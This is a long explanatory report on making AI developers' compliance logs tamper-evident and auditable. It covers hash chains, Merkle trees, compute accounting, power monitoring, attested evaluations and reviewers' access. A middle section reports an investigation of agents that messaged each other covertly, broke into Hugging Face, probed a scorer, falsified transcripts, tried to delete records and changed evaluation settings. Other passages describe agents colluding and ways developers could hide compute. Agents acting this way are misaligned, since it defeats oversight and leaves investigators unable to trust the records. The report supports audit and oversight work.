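| 1. Evaluation: failed (changed to "passed") | 4f9a | c207 |
| 2. Approval | 81be | 3d5f |
| 3. Deployment | e663 | 90a1 |

Records 2 and 3 still have the same text, but their fingerprints no longer match because each fingerprint depends on the previous one. If the forger corrects only the first fingerprint, the second is still wrong, so the forger has to correct every later fingerprint to the end of the log.

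A developer that controls the whole log can recompute all three. The new chain is consistent, so a reviewer who sees only that chain will find nothing wrong. To make such changes detectable, the developer should give the latest fingerprint, e663, to someone outside the company. If that person later recomputes the chain and gets 90a1, they can tell that the log was changed. They can also tell if the developer has deleted the last record. The outsider doesn't need to see the records before the check, and the fingerprint reveals practically nothing about them.

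The developer can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last lodged a fingerprint. If it lodges fingerprints weekly, staff have up to seven days to remove a bad test result. Lodging them hourly shortens that to less than an hour.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes how to protect logs on a machine that an intruder might take over. The machine uses a new secret key for each log entry and erases the old key, so the intruder can't forge entries from before the break-in. This helps a company worried about hackers but is less useful to a reviewer who doubts the company itself, because the company may have controlled the keys from the start.

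### Witnesses, timestamps and write-once storage

Haber and Stornetta wanted a digital equivalent of a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert a new page. In their first scheme, customers send the fingerprints of their documents to a timestamping service. Each customer's certificate includes information from the previous customer's request, and the service later tells the customer who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a document's date can ask the customers immediately before and after for their certificates.

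The service can't backdate a document because the next customer already has a certificate that doesn't mention that document. The only way left to cheat is to invent a chain of false customers longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. An AI developer should therefore use a service with many unrelated customers, not one that serves only its own departments.

Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's fingerprint determines which k people must sign and date it, so a forger can't choose them. If a share α of all possible witnesses would lie, a forger has to try about α⁻ᵏ versions of the document before all k witnesses are dishonest. If a tenth are dishonest and ten must sign, the forger has to try about 10 billion versions. Even if 90 per cent were dishonest, requiring 500 signatures would raise the number of versions to about 8 × 10²².

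An outside timestamp would have defeated the Deloitte auditors who changed their computer clocks. But a timestamp proves only that a document existed by a certain time, and the author may have written it much earlier. A developer could also timestamp both a favourable and an unfavourable report, then show only the favourable one. Putting every report in a single numbered chain makes this harder, because the reviewer can ask about any missing number.

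Some companies use write-once storage, which prevents records from being overwritten or deleted. In their slides on tamper-evident logging, the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach point out that these devices are secure only if they work correctly. An owner might also write a cleaned-up log to a second device and present that one instead. A fingerprint of the original log held elsewhere would expose the substitution, but restoring the original records would require a full copy held by someone else.

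### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain takes a lot of data. To prove that one record belongs to the chain, the developer has to send everything between that record and the lodged fingerprint. A Merkle tree needs far less. It combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left, called the root. For four records with fingerprints f₁ to f₄, it is

root = H(H(f₁, f₂), H(f₃, f₄))

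To prove that record 3 is in the log, the developer sends the record along with f₄ and H(f₁, f₂). The reviewer computes f₃ from the record, combines it with the two fingerprints, and checks that the result equals the lodged root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that a forgery fails because changing any record changes its fingerprint and every fingerprint above it, including the root.

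Doubling the number of records adds only one level to the tree. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records, so 20 fingerprints can prove that a given record is one of them. The reviewer doesn't see the other records, which matters if they contain the developer's trade secrets.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype that needed 3 kilobytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, so a million events would take less than ten minutes.

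Crosby and Wallach's design also lets the log's owner prove that today's log contains everything in last month's, in the same order. Reviewers need this as well as proof that single records are present, because a dishonest developer could keep two logs and show a different one to each reviewer. Reviewers who compare the roots they received will notice the mismatch. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one reviewer is incorruptible and that somebody checks every root. A developer that knows nobody will check a particular entry can change that entry without being caught.

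The same design can prove that a search result is complete. A reviewer could ask for every evaluation of M-42 and receive proof that the developer hadn't left out a failed run. The owner can also delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

Reviewers can divide this work. In its description of similar logs, Google expects ordinary users to make the quick checks and a few dedicated auditors to download the whole data set and do the rest.

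### False entries and missing events

Crosby and Wallach write that a malicious user "could insert garbage". A hash chain would have preserved Jaloma's invented samples, and might have made them more convincing, since each record would have come with a mathematical proof that nobody had altered it. If a team evaluates a model on an unconnected machine, no fingerprint is created, so an auditor can't notice that one is missing.

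Records kept outside the company, such as an evaluator's invoices, a cloud provider's bills or a power company's meter readings, can reveal both altered and missing log entries. If the developer's log lists three evaluations and the evaluator's invoices list four, the fourth needs an explanation. Comparing records from two systems inside the company provides weaker evidence, especially if the same administrator can edit both.

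If there is no second record to compare with the log, a reviewer can find false entries by sampling the log and checking whether the recorded events took place. To find missing entries, the reviewer has to start with actual activity and look for it in the log. For example, the reviewer could choose a chip and an hour at random, find out independently what the chip is doing at that time, and then look for that job in the log.

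If undeclared jobs use one-twelfth of a cluster's chip time, a reviewer who makes 35 random checks has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. But a covert job that runs on 100 chips for three days, in a cluster of 10,000 chips over a month, uses only 0.1 per cent of the chip time, and the reviewer would need 2,995 checks for the same chance. The developer also must not know in advance which chips the reviewer will pick.

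### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the total work a developer declares with what its chips could have done. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the aim as showing that too little unverified computing time remains for a violation.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and a reviewer examines 30 days. The chips have 10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours available. The declared jobs add up to 6.6 million, which leaves 600,000 unexplained. If each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the gap allows

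600,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The gap is less than 1 per cent of that, so the developer can't have used it to train a new frontier model. Reaching the threshold would take a gap of this size every month for more than nine years.

Compute accounting can rule out a secret frontier training run, but it can't show that nobody fine-tuned a model after its safety tests. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so the gap is enough to train an existing trillion-parameter model on another 144 billion tokens, which could change its behaviour a great deal. Even the small covert job from the sampling example could train it on 1.7 billion.

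Most of the gap may have an innocent explanation, such as repairs, crashed jobs or chips waiting for work. The developer can shrink the gap by logging these too, though a reviewer then has to check that chips logged as idle really were idle.

A developer can also hide work inside declared jobs. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a third of their work was repetition. At the rate assumed above, the 6.6 million declared chip-hours represent about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer used a third of those for something else but claimed they were repeated calculations, it could hide about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times the gap.

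The total number of chips also needs checking, since a developer could rent some that aren't on its list. Scher and Thiergart suggest a register of who owns which chips and where they are, and inspectors to count them. For a single company, purchase records and cloud bills would be an easier place to start.

### Power meters as a second record

Every computing operation uses energy, so a meter that the developer can't tamper with might show whether it has declared all its work. But energy use is only a rough guide to the amount of computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much energy Nvidia's A100 chips need per operation. The most energy-intensive kind of operation used about 25 times as much as the least intensive, mainly because of their different number formats.

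They then calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, this share was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared one. When the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions and had other restrictions in place, the share fell to 0.059.

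Even that is a lot for a large cluster. If the 10,000 chips each have a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and the same figure applies, about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations could be hidden from the meter, which is more than the gap in the chip-hours. These are upper bounds that a real cheat might not reach. But the calculation assumes that the declared work ran, which no one can confirm from a power meter alone.

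Meters are better for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing. Training and serving users draw power in different patterns, so the verifier can look for a pattern that doesn't match the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier records a chip's current while it does permitted work, then flags anything that looks different. On one Nvidia H200, this method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, including training disguised in several ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

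The method depends on the first recording. If the verifier leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor raises constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. But the monitor can miss hidden training if the operator contaminates the recording with training. The experiment also used a single chip and a very small model, with 168 million parameters.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) consider using one power meter for a whole site, because a sensor on every chip would be expensive. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall at the same rate. Their program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise they tested escaped detection over a full day in up to 13 per cent of runs, but in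 small-scale training it required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result. All the power readings were simulated, and other equipment whose power use varies at a similar rate could cause false alarms.

### Re-running part of the training

A reviewer can check whether a declared training run happened by repeating part of it. The developer keeps a record of the checkpoints, data, settings and random numbers used. The reviewer starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and sees whether the result matches a later one. If the developer had used data other than what it recorded, the weights should differ.

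Only a small part of the run has to be repeated. As with the purchasing samples, if 5 per cent of the stretches are falsified, checking 59 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the developer falsified only one stretch out of 1,000, the same 59 checks have only about a 6 per cent chance of finding it. The developer should lodge the fingerprints of all its checkpoints before the reviewer chooses which stretches to check. Otherwise, it could prepare honest-looking records for just those stretches.

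The match may not be exact, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The reviewer therefore has to allow a small difference, but not one large enough to hide a real change.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the reviewer needs the developer's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable possessions. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust and reporting only whether the run matched. They acknowledge that building one is "a tall order". Re-running also can't detect a training run that the developer never declared, so it has to be combined with compute accounting.

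### Attested evaluations and model identity

Hardware can also provide evidence of what it ran. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes remote attestation as a way to prove to someone who can't inspect the machine that a program in such an area is running as expected. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a fingerprint of the software.

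*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety evaluations. The developer sends its encrypted model to the protected area and the auditor sends encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The protected area runs the test and records the score in a public log, with fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test program. When people later use the model, a second protected area runs only weights whose fingerprint matches the logged one.

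This would prevent what happened in M-43, the hypothetical release in which the developer tested checkpoint K1 but deployed K2, because the fingerprints wouldn't match and K2 wouldn't run. Keeping the questions secret also stops the developer from practising on them.

The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. These are the figures for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

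| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, unprotected | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| AI chip, unprotected | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Protection made the test 2.2 times as expensive on the same kind of processor. By the prices in the table, the protected test cost about 48 times as much as running it on an AI chip. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the processor without protection. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version on suitable AI chips could reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

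Attestation itself takes very little time. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the whole exchange took about 1.18 seconds on a system with an H200, 1.27 per cent longer than the hardware's built-in method. A developer could easily run it once for each evaluation.

As the accuracy column shows, compressing the model to fit into the protected area made it 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the full version on the AI chip. The researchers' system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but a test of the compressed model could still miss a dangerous ability that the full one has.

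That proof is a simple provenance record, which shows where a model came from and what has happened to it since. Schnabl and colleagues suggest extending it to fine-tuning, which would let a developer prove that K2 came from K1. Scher and Thiergart describe more ambitious audit trails, similar to version histories for code, that could show whether two models differ by only a few changes. They note that keeping such a trail secure requires trusting all the hardware and software it runs on.

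In Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang complains that the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the one they use tomorrow. Tang's proposal has three steps:

- The developer publishes a fingerprint of each deployed version as part of the model's name.
- It runs the published safety tests in a trusted execution environment and keeps complete transcripts that nobody can change.
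- It deposits a copy of the model with a third party and commits in advance to when the copy will become public, for example once openly available models already pose greater risks of every kind it tracks.

The last step would let anyone repeat the tests, but possibly not until years after the release. To check the results exactly, they would also need software that always gives the same answer to the same question. The post contains no test or cost estimate.

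### How ready these methods are

Scher and Thiergart rated the methods in a report dated November 2024, which they posted more widely in 2025. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some invention, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. They rated a detailed register of how chips are used as high and estimated that it could be ready in under a year.

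| Method | Rating | Time to design and introduce | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power signatures of permitted work | High | Under 2 years | Worked on one chip (Kimpson) |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year | Power readings alone leave wide uncertainty (Kimpson and colleagues) |
| Partial re-running | Medium | 1 to 5 years | Could greatly narrow that uncertainty (Kimpson and colleagues) |
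| Proof that the tested and deployed models are the same | Medium | 1 to 4 years | Prototype with a small model (Schnabl and colleagues) |

Scher and Thiergart estimated these times by assuming a political effort like the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates. No such effort has followed, so the methods aren't necessarily ready now that two years have passed. Kimpson and colleagues write in their 2026 paper on covert compute that the tamper-resistant monitoring software needed to trust a chip's own readings doesn't exist yet.

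Attestation also has to resist tampering by the machine's owner. Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's protected mode for its H100 chips worked on only one chip at a time and was not designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Everyone involved must trust the chip's manufacturer too. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which manufacturer's proof to believe, but every additional machine is another place the model could leak from.

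These ratings are for agreements between countries, where a government might spend heavily on cheating. A company facing an ordinary compliance review would usually have fewer resources and more employees who could report cheating, so weaker protection might be enough. Hash chains and outside witnesses need no new hardware, so a developer could start sending its auditor a daily fingerprint of its logs now.

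## Disclosed lapses and log-based investigations at AI companies

Outside investigators have used an AI developer's own records to reconstruct a serious incident at least once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, mostly from records the investigators analysed during six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They studied the agents' conduct, not whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework, but a compliance review would run into many of the same problems with records.

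### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The investigators had two main sets of records. The first was a copy of the part of the store that served as a message board. It held about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files, from which the investigators recovered some 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. An auditor would need to link records in the same way, for example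 between an approval system and a training cluster.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover those with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI did retrieve exact times. The estimates were good enough to chart the attack hour by hour. But an auditor deciding whether an approval came just before or just after a deployment would want a recorded time for both.

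OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, a small and unrepresentative selection it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. A reviewer with no right to ask for more would have seen only the first selection, about 22 per cent of the final total.

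To estimate what was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself, because most transcripts had gaps. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If they found the actions behind 91 of the messages, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 95 per cent.

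In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record to show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but their search missed at least one known case, and a better forgery would be harder to find. Many agents also aimed to edit or delete their records afterwards. The investigators saw no agent succeed but couldn't rule it out. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the cluster that hosted the message board by July 19, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20, so agents could have altered the evidence before anyone collected it.

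The transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described differences between two data sets that didn't exist. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

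### What the investigation could not settle

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they hid it or worked together. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their deeper access to the company's systems after July 13, both of which OpenAI had disclosed elsewhere.

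The investigators therefore couldn't tell whether staff had missed a required step. To find out, they would have needed records of who approved the test, what network access that person had agreed to, and who received any warnings. METR had earlier proposed a broader investigation, which according to The Decoder would cover which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

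Access also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The investigators could request data but not search the company's systems, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A financial auditor with a legal right to do the work would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

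### Missed, late and disputed steps

Nobody appears to have published a similar investigation of whether a developer followed its own procedures. Information about lapses comes from company disclosures, former employees and outsiders comparing public documents.

One early case closely resembles the invented release that was approved only after deployment. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that ran on an early GPT-4 model from OpenAI. A joint board of the two companies was supposed to review such deployments first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that the test had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed that the board had approved the test only afterwards. Checking logs against the rule "no deployment before approval" would have caught the lapse if someone had logged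 the small trial in one country as a deployment.

In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished the evaluations three days late and that its documentation procedures had been unclear. It judged that these problems had posed little risk. Anthropic also changed a 2023 promise to define each new level of safety measures by the time its models reached the previous level, and critics objected to the change in 2025. An auditor would see this change only by comparing successive versions of the policy.

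Some more recent disputes are about what counts as a release. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) found that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing a safety report. Google called the launch experimental and published a report in April. gentic.news, a minor outlet, describes a 2026 allegation that Anthropic may have failed to apply its policy properly to newer kinds of access, such as limited previews. This is weak evidence of a lapse, but what counts as a release is ambiguous. If a developer can call a launch a "preview" and its rules apply only to events labelled "deploy", a check may skip the launch entirely.

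The most serious allegation came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which accused OpenAI of breaking California's Senate Bill 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported in February. The law requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. The model had reached OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, which the Midas Project said required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

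OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, while conceding that the wording was "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, as Fortune explains, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. The two readings give different rules, where ∧ means "and":

G((deploy(m) ∧ high cyber(m)) → O safeguards(m))

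G((deploy(m) ∧ high cyber(m) ∧ autonomous(m)) → O safeguards(m))

Suppose a log shows that OpenAI released a model with high cyber capability and no safeguards. That would break the first rule, but it would break the second only if someone had also recorded that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI assesses itself. So even a complete and accurate log might not settle the dispute.

OpenAI said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it released with the model. I think that was too late to be convincing, even if the company had always intended that reading. A list of controls dated before the evaluation would have been much better evidence. The stakes are higher than for the earlier lapses because SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance and, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes, allows the state's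 attorney general to impose civil penalties.

| Promised step | What happened | How it became known | Could a log check have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint board reviews GPT-4 deployments first (2022) | Approval came after a trial in India | Former employee, then Microsoft | Yes, if the trial was logged as a deployment |
| Anthropic evaluates models every three months | One round was three days late | Anthropic's own review | Yes |
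| Anthropic defines each safety level in advance | It later changed the promise | Outside critics | Only by comparing versions of the policy |
| Google publishes safety reports for significant models | The report for Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks after launch | Journalists | Yes, from public dates, if an experimental launch counts |
| OpenAI adds safeguards to models with high cyber risk | They were allegedly missing from GPT-5.3-Codex | A watchdog group | Only after someone settles what the rule means |
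| OpenAI's models meet its standards before release | It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report | Yes, if the log records the rejection |

### A release that OpenAI stopped

The last row is a case where safety tests reportedly stopped a release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which look for behaviour its developers don't want. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised.

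A conformance check could easily give a developer a worse score for rejecting a dangerous model than for releasing one without approval. Suppose a model goes through registration, evaluation and a safety report, and then managers reject it. The trace is ⟨T, E, S⟩. Once the case is closed, ordinary trace alignment counts approval and deployment as two missing steps, out of a worst case of 3 + 5 = 8, so fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A model released without approval scores 0.89.

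The remedy is to add a second permitted ending, in which a rejection follows the report. The trace of a stopped release would then have a fitness of 1. Recording the rejection with a reason would also help an auditor distinguish a model that failed its safety tests from one that the company abandoned because it cost too much to run. The rule "no deployment before approval" can't distinguish them, because it holds whenever there is no deployment.

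One stopped release is useful evidence that a company's release review can work, though it doesn't show that it always does. If an auditor finds that a company has approved every model it considered, the models might all have been good, or the committee might be one that would approve any model.

### What embedded reviewers can see

Outside reviewers have recently gained more access to developers' records. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from drafts and other material that Anthropic chose to share. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review. A year later, some reviews were still done on narrow terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,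 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members got company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require some redactions.

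In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to trust METR.

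OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the text on what each assessor may examine.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, and monitoring records | First phase covers one large training run |
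| Apollo Research | Checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, and behaviour that monitors flagged | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff say |
| Transluce | Selected alignment evaluations, old transcripts and safety-case documents | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

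Time is also limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

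NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The lack of access to Slack messages would matter in a compliance review, as missing messages did at JPMorgan.

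These arrangements give reviewers access to some logs, but the transcripts and monitoring records that OpenAI has agreed to share mostly show what models did. Neither company appears to have publicly promised access to approval records, release-pipeline logs or the training scheduler's job list, though Anthropic's employee-like access may include some of these in practice.

Reviewers might want such records even for the work they do now. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and cites whether monitors cover every deployment as an example. A reviewer could check this by comparing a list of deployments with a list of monitored ones, which is much easier than judging a model's intentions.

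### Software repositories as event logs

Researchers have tested process mining on one kind of record that every AI developer keeps, the history of its code. In *Process Mining Software Repositories*, Poncin, Serebrenik and van den Brand (2011) combined version histories, bug trackers and mailing-list archives into one log, which they used to study developers' roles and how projects handled bugs. They first had to match emails about a file with changes to that file and with the bug reports that prompted those changes.

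Gupta and Sureka's *Nirikshan* (2014) went further by including conformance checking. It compared the recorded histories of Firefox bug reports with the project's prescribed workflow, and also looked for loops, bottlenecks and reopened bugs. Software teams, like AI researchers, do a lot of irregular work, so the study is encouraging evidence that the method can run on logs of such work. But the researchers were looking for inefficiency and inconsistency, and people in these projects had little reason to hide a reopened bug.

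Software teams commonly require someone other than the author to approve a change before it enters the main version of the code. This rule has the same form as a release gate, and code-hosting services can enforce it automatically. An auditor could use the service's records to check whether the rule was followed and whether administrators temporarily switched it off.

The code history alone doesn't reliably show who made a change or when. In Git, the most widely used version-control system, each saved change includes a fingerprint of the one before, so the history is a hash chain. But the author's name and the date come from settings on the author's computer, so anyone can enter a false name or date. Someone with enough permissions can also rewrite the history and replace the shared copy. The hosting service's record of which account uploaded what, and when, is therefore more useful to an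 auditor than the name and date on the change.

### AI agents in the actor column

An auditor learns less from an accurate account name when AI agents do most of the work. Anthropic stated in a securities filing, which Infobae reported in October 2026, that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the log may attribute a change in the evaluation code to the engineer, who had only asked the agent to fix something else. The log would need to identify the agent, its model version, the account whose permissions it used, and the person or agent that assigned the task.

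The names agents give themselves are a poor guide to which agent did what. The agents in the Hugging Face incident named themselves, and Wijk and colleagues at first mistook part of one name for a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work. Agents also passed tasks to one another, so the agent that carried out an action was often several steps removed from the one that had thought of it.

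Separation of duties also becomes harder to define when the reviewers are AI models. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of dangerous changes. Adding a second reviewer who makes independent mistakes would reduce that to 1 per cent (0.1²). If the second reviewer is a copy of the same model and misses exactly the same changes, the figure stays at 10 per cent, even though the log lists two reviewers. Two copies could also cooperate, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did. For important approvals, a developer could require a person, or at least a different model, and the log would have to record which one gave the approval.

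An agent may also be able to change the procedure or the record. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in the newsletter *AI #195* (2026) that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. If something similar happened before a release, the trace could still be ⟨T, E, S, A, D⟩, because the evaluation would have run, but with the wrong settings. An auditor could catch the change by comparing a fingerprint of the settings staff approved with one taken when the evaluation started, provided the agents couldn't alter either fingerprint.

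*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that developers should treat the systems that record agents' actions as critical to security and everything an agent writes as untrusted. An agent with administrator rights over its own logs could delete them, just as the laboratory analysts at Ava could delete their test results. Immediately sending each record to a system that the agent can't write to would prevent later editing, but not false entries like those in the OpenAI transcripts. To catch false entries, the developer needs a record that the agent can't write or alter, such as the host computer's list of the commands it ran.

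Rein writes that agents have so far been fairly bad at hiding what they did, and that recent incidents have left plenty of evidence in the agents' reasoning and in logs. This may not last. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on December 2, 2026, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The METR investigators could follow the attack largely because the agents wrote down their reasoning. If agents stopped doing this, an approval log would be just as complete, but an investigator trying to find out why an agent had changed a setting might have little other evidence.

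## Which logs developers would have to keep, and what the law already requires

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to estimate when each agent acted, because OpenAI couldn't readily recover the exact times. A compliance reviewer would have the same trouble with any detail that a developer hadn't set up its systems to record. Developers therefore have to decide what to record before the work starts, and the law so far leaves most of that decision to them.

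### A minimum set of records

No regulator appears to have published a list of the logs needed to check a safety framework, so the table below is inferred from the failures described in earlier sections. An asterisk marks a type of record that also appears in the 2026 auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues or in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Even in those rows, the exact fields and second sources are inferred.

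| Stage and record | Fields | System that produces it | Independent second source | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: registration | Run, purpose, owner, start and end, starting checkpoint | Job scheduler | Cloud bills, power readings | Did the developer declare every run? |
| Training: configuration and data* | Fingerprints of the code, settings and data set | Code repository, data store | Re-running part of the training | Did the run use what the developer declared? |
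| Training: checkpoints | Fingerprint, parent or parents, time saved | Model store | Fingerprints lodged outside the company | Which earlier model did this one come from? |
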